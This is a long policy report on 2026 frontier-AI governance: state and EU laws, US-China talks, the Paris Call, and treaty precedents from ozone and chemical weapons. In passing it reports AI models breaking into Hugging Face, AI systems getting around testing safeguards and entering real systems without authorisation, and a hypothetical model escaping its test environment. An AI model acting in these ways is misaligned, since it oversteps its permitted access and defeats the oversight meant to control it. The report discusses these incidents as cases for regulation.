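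California's duty to report AI incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, in one of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026. The break-in therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty, unless the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

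### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking power as broad, so the regulator could add detail that California's law lacks.

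Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds an outside check by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflict of interest (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Under the other two laws, an attorney general may never learn that a company skipped an internal test, and audits could help with this.

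| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Companies with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Largest developers, with over $500 million in revenue |
| Following the published framework | Required; departures punishable | Required | Annual outside audit of compliance |
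| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for New York's fines come from a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The fines in all three states are small for these companies. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company that expected to earn far more from an early release could afford to pay. The risk of a public lawsuit may deter such a company more than the fine.

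Together, the three laws have created what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a de facto national standard, because developers operate both in those states and nationwide. Foreign users may benefit too, since a company is unlikely to run a separate safety process just for Californians.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's AI safety law gives foreign governments a right to enforce it. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for fines, although safety staff can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting dangers or violations. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 lets officials share the reports with the federal government and state bodies, but it does not mention foreign governments. New York's regulator may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase that might be broad enough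 to include a foreign regulator.

The California and New York laws also largely exempt federal activity. Both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required a company to remove a safeguard promised in its framework, California could not enforce that promise.

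None of the three laws limits the speed of AI development. In September 2026, five of their legislative sponsors asked the companies to negotiate a limit themselves. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. If a company wrote such an agreement into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could punish it for breaking the agreement, though the company could later rewrite the framework.

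### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order to agencies cannot repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to displace it by statute. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

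Despite the order, New York adopted its final amendments three months later, and Illinois passed its law that summer. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. California's law remained in force in late 2026, but proposals to override state laws, including Anthropic's draft bill, were still circulating in Congress. A foreign government that relies on the state laws should watch Congress as closely as it watches the companies.

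### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. Its most demanding duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

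The code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company must adopt a framework, assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and send the AI Office a report on each model. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the company now answers to a regulator.

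Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the other chapters, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission can take this into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, does not have to use the code's methods, but it must meet the same legal duties, including managing severe risks, and prove in some other way that it has done so.

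The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

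European officials can hold OpenAI to promises that Washington treats as voluntary. In the September 2026 accord, the White House asked American companies to accept outside audits but did not legally require them to. If OpenAI failed to assess a severe risk in a model it sold in Europe, the European Commission could fine it, regardless of the White House's position on international rules.

The Trump administration has objected to this kind of power from the start. In Paris in February 2025, Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code, and in August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The administration can fairly object that companies based in California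 must follow rules written by officials Americans did not elect. But governments routinely set safety rules for imported products, as the United States does for European cars and medicines.

The Act applies only in the European market, so a company can avoid it by withholding a model from Europe. It also does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US government could also obstruct enforcement. If the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from a model, as it did with Fable 5, and the Commission demanded access to it, the developer could not obey both and might have to leave the European market.

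### Contracts, consumers and investors

A foreign government can make its own contract with a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute relies mainly on voluntary cooperation, but a government that buys a company's services has bargaining power. It could insist on early access for its testers, prompt incident reports and a fixed payment if the company fails to provide them. These terms would be more precise than most public commitments, and the government could sue to enforce them. But it probably couldn't obtain access that an American export order prohibited, and the contract wouldn't bind the company's rivals. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon showed that a contractual limit also has little force if the party entitled to enforce it can't detect violations.

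Consumer law can apply when a company uses a safety promise to win customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could similarly act against a company that falsely claimed its model had passed outside tests, if the claim mattered to customers. European law comes closer to enforcing the promise itself. Breaking a code of conduct that a company advertised as binding can count as misleading consumers, provided that the commitment was firm and verifiable and the breach would affect their decisions. A promise of an outside test before every release might meet that standard, unlike a general statement such as "We take safety seriously."

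Consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing most safety frameworks, because few customers choose a chatbot for the company's policy on biological weapons. It also does little about models that a company uses only internally. And since the president appoints the FTC's commissioners, an administration that opposes AI regulation is unlikely to encourage the agency to bring cases over broken safety commitments.

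Securities law became more important for Anthropic when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in share-offering documents without proving intent to deceive. For most later statements, they must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. Investors could sue, for example, if Anthropic told them it tested every new model under its safety policy but had secretly skipped the tests, and the share price fell when the truth came out.

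In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. An AI developer that concealed a dangerous flaw in a model could face a similar case.

But securities law protects investors' money, not the people a model might harm. Anthropic could openly abandon a safety promise without deceiving anyone, and if that let it release a profitable model sooner, its shares might rise. A foreign government could sue only as an investor, for instance through a sovereign wealth fund, and would recover at most what it had lost on its shares.

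## How do these gaps affect negotiations between governments?

A developer can't sign a treaty, but it can influence what its home government will sign. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the best-known account of how domestic groups do this. His *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes a negotiator as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and one with the people at home who can block a deal, such as legislators, ministries, or an industry whose cooperation the deal requires. A concession that wins over foreign counterparts may lose support at home.

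Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of agreements a negotiator could get accepted at home. Two states can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. A wide win-set makes a deal more likely but weakens the negotiator, because the other side can push for the terms it likes best. A negotiator with a narrow win-set can reply, sometimes truthfully, that the legislature would never accept more concessions. Putnam added that leaders have preferences of their own, so an unwilling president can stop a deal that everyone else at home would accept.

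### An invented example

Suppose governments rank possible AI agreements by strictness on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no international rules. An agreement at 2 sets up a hotline for incidents, and one at 3 adds common testing methods. An agreement at 5 requires tests that inspectors check, one at 7 limits the pace of development, and one at 10 bans training more capable models.

Washington will accept anything from 0 to 3, Beijing anything from 2 to 5, and American developers anything from 0 to 7. A deal is possible only from 2 to 3. Beijing considers an agreement at 1 too weak to sign, and Washington refuses one at 4. The developers' willingness to accept 4 doesn't make a deal there possible, because they don't sign treaties.

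The developers' support widens the American range only if fear of industry resistance was limiting it. Perhaps American officials would accept 5 themselves, but expect the developers to persuade Congress to reject anything above 3. If the developers then announce that they accept up to 7, the officials can move to 5. But if the president believes that any rule above 3 would give China the lead, the announcement doesn't widen the range.

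| Situation | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Officials had feared industry resistance, and developers now support stricter rules | 0 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| The president personally refuses anything above 3, whatever developers support | 0 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers oppose anything above 1 and can block it in Congress | 0 to 1 | 2 to 5 | None |

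The last row shows that developers may be better at preventing an agreement than at producing one, because an agreement needs several things besides their support, while their opposition alone can be enough to block it.

Real talks involve more than a single scale, since a government might accept stricter testing in exchange for something unrelated, such as access to advanced chips. Still, the example helps identify what one would need to know about Washington in 2026. Trump's stated reasons were competition with China and dislike of global regulation. If he meant them, his position is closest to the third row, and the support of Anthropic and OpenAI would not change it much. Fear of industry resistance may also have played some part, since Meta opposes even short delays.

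### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before American executives addressed the Security Council, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, as well as warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

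They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

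The word "explore" implies little commitment, and the leaders do not specify who would make the tests mandatory. Even so, the appeal goes well beyond what Washington had accepted and is much closer to the requests of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both wanted international standards for testing.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. No leader from the United States, China, Britain or France signed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) noted that the absence of the United States and China left doubts about global rules for frontier AI.

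Of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, only Cohere in Canada and the two companies in the United Arab Emirates are headquartered in a country that signed the call. Most of the call's signatories therefore have little power over the companies they were addressing. The European Commission is the main exception, because it can restrict models sold in the EU.

The missing signatures can mean different things. Burnham faced criticism for staying out, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham: Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder*, but he told the General Assembly that Britain's G20 plan could include other countries' initiatives, such as Norway's. France's foreign minister asked for a global mechanism two days after the launch, so France is unlikely to have objected to exploring an institution. Both governments may have stayed out simply because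 they were promoting their own initiatives.

By late November the call had gained recognition but not produced an institution. Participants in Macron's November talks named it as part of the groundwork for their declaration. A Finnish minister said a UN special summit on AI safety, held in Barbados on 23 November, had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states still needed to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

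### The US-China dialogue

Meanwhile, the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, were holding their own talks. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

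Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. The dialogue was the first of Trump's second term, but Biden administration officials had discussed AI risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators left American controls on chip exports out of the AI talks, although loosening those controls was one of Xi's main aims that week. Leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on a hotline. It also removed the most obvious thing Washington could have offered Beijing in return for accepting something stricter.

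Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government then published its own summary of what they had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". In otherwise nearly identical wording, both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

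On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to share their methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and of keeping people in charge of the technology. Sharing methods would not require either country to test anything, but it would be a first step towards tests that both recognised, which the companies had asked for and Kratsios had not offered.

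A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert. If a Chinese model escaped its test environment and someone caught it within an hour, Beijing could reasonably argue that there was nothing to report.

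An American promise to notify China of AI incidents depends partly on companies reporting them voluntarily. A developer usually learns of an incident first, so the US government can warn China only about what the developer discloses. California's reporting duty probably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the White House accord imposes no legal duty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The word "major" could leave many smaller actions open to autonomous AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*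 (2026), does not mention a military agreement, only that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, but a third country could not hold it to Bessent's version.

Bessent's account also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which lost its military business partly because it would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare. But the administration had not necessarily adopted Anthropic's view. Hegseth had objected to giving a supplier a veto, and Pentagon policy already required some human judgment over the use of force. Trump could accept a similar principle from another head of state without giving any company a say in how the Pentagon applied it.

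Neither published account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an exchange of testing methods. Competition continued, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He expected the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

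### When companies show that a rule is feasible

Governments often don't know whether a developer could follow a proposed rule, or what resources that would take. A company can answer part of that question by voluntarily doing what the rule would require. After Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, other developers could no longer argue convincingly that such access was impossible. OpenAI gave negotiators a figure to work with when it published an estimate of the computing power its new monitoring needed.

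The Paris Call of 9 November contains the clearest signs of this effect. The signatories say their common evaluation framework will build "on existing frameworks" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, so it would have had difficulty arguing that the shutdown promise was impractical.

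Existing practice can limit what negotiators ask of companies. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access could argue that it is already complying. Negotiators who rely on companies to judge what is possible will also miss measures that would work but that no company has wanted to try.

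Inspections that are feasible inside one company may also be impossible between rival states. Anthropic chose METR and can redact METR's reports. A Chinese inspector in the same office would raise fears of espionage that METR's staff do not, and American officials would probably refuse entry. Evaluators inside American companies have shown that outsiders can examine a frontier model, but not that the United States and China could examine each other's.

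### Pressure on the company's own government

Companies can also make it harder for their own government to refuse. When a developer asks for regulation, officials can no longer say that they oppose it to protect that developer, and politicians who want the rule can cite the developer's support. The order of events in September 2026 seems to fit this explanation well. Amodei published his case for pacing on 12 September, Washington proposed the alert system on 20 September, and Trump signed the White House accord with the developers on 29 September.

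The sequence of events is weaker evidence that Amodei influenced Bessent than it first appears. Roytburg noted that Bessent's proposal resembled what Amodei asked of the Security Council. But Amodei spoke on 23 September, three days after Bessent announced the proposal, so the speech can't have caused it. The earlier essay could have contributed. But Bessent and Amodei both knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that incident might have led each of them to want a warning system independently. Officials preparing a presidential summit also need something for the leaders to agree on, and a hotline commits them to little.

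Company pressure was probably not the main cause, because the administration refused two of the points that mattered most to the companies: an international standards body and, for Anthropic, a limit on pace. The measure it accepted fitted its existing preference for dealing directly with Beijing. Altman had asked for reporting channels that included companies as well as governments, but the announced channel is between the two governments.

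The accord is better evidence of company influence. The outside auditors it provided for resembled the evaluators Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, and the companies signed it themselves. But it is a domestic, voluntary agreement, so it suggests that developers can influence what the White House asks of them more easily than what it will promise other states.

Company pressure can make an international agreement harder to reach. Anthropic wants the United States to seek agreements with China, but it has also long supported strict controls on chip exports, which Beijing resents. These positions are consistent if the controls preserve a lead that gives Washington time to negotiate. But American diplomats would still have to get more from Beijing while withholding what it most wants. The extent of Anthropic's influence on the November restrictions is unknown.

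### How foreign governments use the split

Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been losing the argument at home. Foreign pressure helped them win it. Putnam doubted that either the pressure or the officials' support would have been enough alone.

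Foreign governments can similarly use the split between American developers and Washington. France brought Altman and Amodei into the Security Council meeting, where diplomats could hear them ask for the rules that the American delegate rejected. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call cited executives' warnings. Such statements from executives are much more awkward for Washington than a complaint from a government with no frontier developer, because officials can't easily claim that the people who build the models don't understand them.

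Macron took this further in November by asking companies to sign a declaration alongside governments. The Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries as signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, as did the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan. The United States did not sign, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Stanciuc lists only six of the nine countries and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, so some signatures may have changed around publication.

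American companies had made promises to foreign leaders that their home government had declined to make. This gave Macron commitments he could not have obtained from Washington, but they come only from the companies that signed and do not bind the United States. In the declaration, the signatories also promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The US government had set no binding standards of that kind, so the promise added less for American developers than it seems to.

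There is little sign that the split has moved Washington's international position. Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Ten days after the Paris talks, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. The Bonn example may explain why, since the people who already agreed with the foreign demands in 1978 worked inside the governments concerned, while Amodei and Altman work outside theirs. The Pentagon also treated Anthropic as an adversary for much of the year. A foreign government would probably gain more from an ally in the Treasury or the Commerce Department than from another chief executive's signature.

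Foreign negotiators could also misread the gap between companies and their government. In the invented example, Beijing might hear that American developers accept 7, conclude that Washington's limit of 3 is a bluff, and hold out for 5. If the limit is real, Beijing loses a deal at 3 that both governments would have accepted. China does not seem to have made this mistake in 2026, when it accepted a modest hotline, but its own reluctance to limit development may explain that decision equally well.

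### When voluntary promises replace a treaty

A government that does not want a treaty can point to what companies have already promised and argue that states need do no more. The White House accord suits this argument because, six days after Kratsios rejected new global structures, the administration could show that six companies had accepted outside checks. An American diplomat could make the same argument to any state that asked for binding rules.

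Governments that favour rules may also settle for promises, because companies are often quicker to sign than states and a leader who has hosted a summit wants a result to announce. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call as weak, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. If Macron's guests had kept negotiating over such limits, they might have reached a stronger agreement or none at all.

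The accord probably did not cause American resistance to a treaty, because Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February, seven months before the companies signed. Washington would probably have refused a treaty in September even without the accord, though the companies' voluntary promises gave it a better excuse. To show that such promises had displaced a treaty, one would need an example of a government that had been moving towards binding rules and stopped because companies had offered something instead, and the autumn's events don't include one.

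Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for law, as they did in California, and could do so internationally. Companies that already submit to outside evaluation have less to lose from a treaty requiring it, and would gain something if the treaty also bound their competitors. Whether a promise leads to a binding rule or replaces it depends largely on whether some government keeps asking for the rule after the companies have signed.

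### The self-interest objection

Many people suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that only companies like them could meet. Extensive testing and verification are expensive, and a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a new one. The developer of an open-weight model also couldn't follow some rules, such as a duty to withdraw a dangerous model, however much it spent.

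Clément Delangue, whose company hosts open models, warned the Security Council about concentrated control of AI. Roytburg observed that a few well-funded companies can most easily satisfy the safety regime Anthropic and OpenAI proposed. Pielemeier and colleagues count Cohere among the competitors that pushed back against the calls for regulation, and link to a post in which Cohere asks who gets to define the rules. Analysts and former government evaluators said in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

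Pakistan's warning about safety measures that deny countries technology is more about states than companies. An agreement on dangerous models might also keep a poorer country from buying advanced chips or downloading the open models it can afford. To that country, a safety agreement led by Washington and a few American companies could look much like an export control.

The White House has also raised this objection. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. Anthropic can now add that the federal law it wants would let the government block Anthropic's own models and would slow the leading developers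 first.

A revenue threshold that limits a rule to the largest developers is a good reply to the complaint about costs, because start-ups don't have to pay to comply. It is a weaker reply to concerns about openness, because it does nothing for a large developer such as Moonshot whose business depends on releasing its models' parameters. It also doesn't help Pakistan, which wants access to the technology, not an exemption from testing it.

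A company's self-interest is not evidence that a rule is bad. Boeing and Airbus benefit from safety standards that a new manufacturer would struggle to meet, as do passengers. A better test is whether a rule's details serve its stated purpose or mainly exclude competitors. A requirement to test whether models help with biological weapons serves its purpose for both open and closed models. A requirement that every developer monitor its users would in effect ban open-weight models, including harmless ones, so it would need much stronger justification.

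The Paris text suggests the two camps can agree on some of this. The duty to shut models down covers only operations within a developer's control, so it does not apply to copies that others have downloaded. Developers acknowledged both the benefits of open-weight development and the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face, Mistral and Cohere all signed the text. The camps also overlap. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google, which runs its best models on its own servers, joined a statement in July endorsing open-weight models.

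How access would be financed is less settled. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories promised poorer countries expertise and trusted evaluation, but not chips or models, and Washington tightened its chip controls two months later. A government in Pakistan's position could agree with every safety test in the call and still reasonably ask what it would receive for signing.

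## What happened in earlier treaties when industry and government disagreed?

American companies and their government also disagreed over international rules on the ozone layer, chemical weapons, biological weapons, climate and cyberspace. The United States joined binding treaties on ozone and chemical weapons but withdrew from the biological weapons talks. Its position on climate and cyberspace changed when a new president took office.

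### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat" to health or the environment, while it urged Congress to wait for more research (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

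The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in the late 1970s. Most European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont learned that a rule in one country could shift business to its foreign competitors. It helped organise an industry alliance against further limits, and when political pressure eased in the early 1980s, it stopped funding research on alternatives.

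British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In the summer of 1986, DuPont's scientists found that growth in CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company publicly supported an international cap. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to end production within about ten years, while DuPont wanted to take 20 to 30. DuPont supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut over roughly a decade.

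*Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in the same year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". That was consistent with its support for the treaty, because DuPont wanted a rule that also bound the Europeans, preferably one that took effect slowly. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It kept its promise about 13 years after making it, and it decided for itself when the research was credible enough.

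Historians disagree about how much DuPont's CFC substitutes mattered to the ozone treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price, but customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* likewise argues that progress on substitutes came first and made the politics easier.

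Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether substitutes were ready by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate chemicals. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. Patents on the substitutes then rose by about 400% relative to similar industrial chemicals unconnected to ozone, or by 135% under a different statistical method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding a finished invention would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed.

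The two accounts can be reconciled. The prospect of substitutes helps explain why DuPont supported the treaty, and the treaty in turn helps explain why the substitutes arrived. Chemists had known of promising molecules for years, but they still had to find out whether the molecules were toxic and how to use them in real equipment. DuPont could have backed the treaty because it expected to beat its competitors in developing substitutes, even though that competition had hardly begun. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company spent over $75 million on alternatives in 1988 and 1989, after about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. Falkner argues that companies' technical choices then influenced how fast governments tightened the treaty.

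The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Developing countries objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Nobody has offered Pakistan anything similar for joining an AI agreement.

AI developers have no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers a more expensive replacement, but a developer that delays its next model has only its existing models to sell. Governments could also measure compliance in tonnes of CFCs, but they have no such unit for dangerous AI capabilities.

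### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit ordinary factories to check compliance. The inspections are necessary because many of the ingredients also have innocent uses. For example, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink can be turned into mustard agent in one step, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

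Part of the American chemical industry made chemical weapons in the First World War and successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. By 1978 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a ban. American companies had stopped making the weapons, and the association thought it would get a better treaty by helping to write it. It also worried about the industry's reputation, which had suffered from the use of napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam.

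Companies tested draft inspection rules in the field, and their experts helped diplomats write procedures that protected trade secrets. A plant can cover sensitive equipment, for instance, and its government can negotiate in advance which areas inspectors may enter. In 1991 the industry asked for wider inspections than the negotiators had planned, covering any plant capable of making the weapons or their ingredients, so that the burden would not fall mainly on Western companies. The US government liked the idea at first but retreated when it realised that it could expose secret military sites.

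When the treaty reached the Senate, the main disagreement was within the government. President Bill Clinton wanted to ratify it, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed ratification. At a hearing transcribed in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Helms said that the trade association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that big companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies was a "barrier to entry" for smaller ones. Critics make much the same complaint about the AI rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want.

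Frederick Webber, the association's president, replied that a third of its members had sales below $100 million, and that only about 200 facilities would face both reporting and inspection. A manager at Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, still worried that inspectors could copy its process by seeing how its equipment was arranged and what temperatures it used. A Commerce Department official said the government would agree with the company beforehand on what to keep hidden. The inspectors needed to know only that the plant was not making a banned chemical. The official could be this specific because of years of work on the inspection rules.

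The industry also had money at stake, because the treaty restricted chemical trade with countries that stayed out. In a letter quoted in a Senate debate, published on the government site govinfo, 53 chief executives warned that their companies could lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" if the United States didn't join. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper opposing ratification, the Heritage Foundation suspected that the companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful.

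The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Accounts differ on how much credit industry deserves. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, considers industry's campaign important, but also lists the approaching deadline, military support and a new foreign policy team that made the treaty a priority. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, put more weight on party politics. All three writers worked to get the treaty ratified, so they were not neutral about its opponents.

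The near-defeat of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996 supports the emphasis on politics. Industry supported the treaty then too, but some Republican staff had stopped meeting its lobbyists, and the Clinton administration withdrew the treaty because it expected to lose the vote. Industry's position was the same when the Senate approved the treaty seven months later, but by then the presidential election was over, the deadline was near, and the White House was finally working to win the vote.

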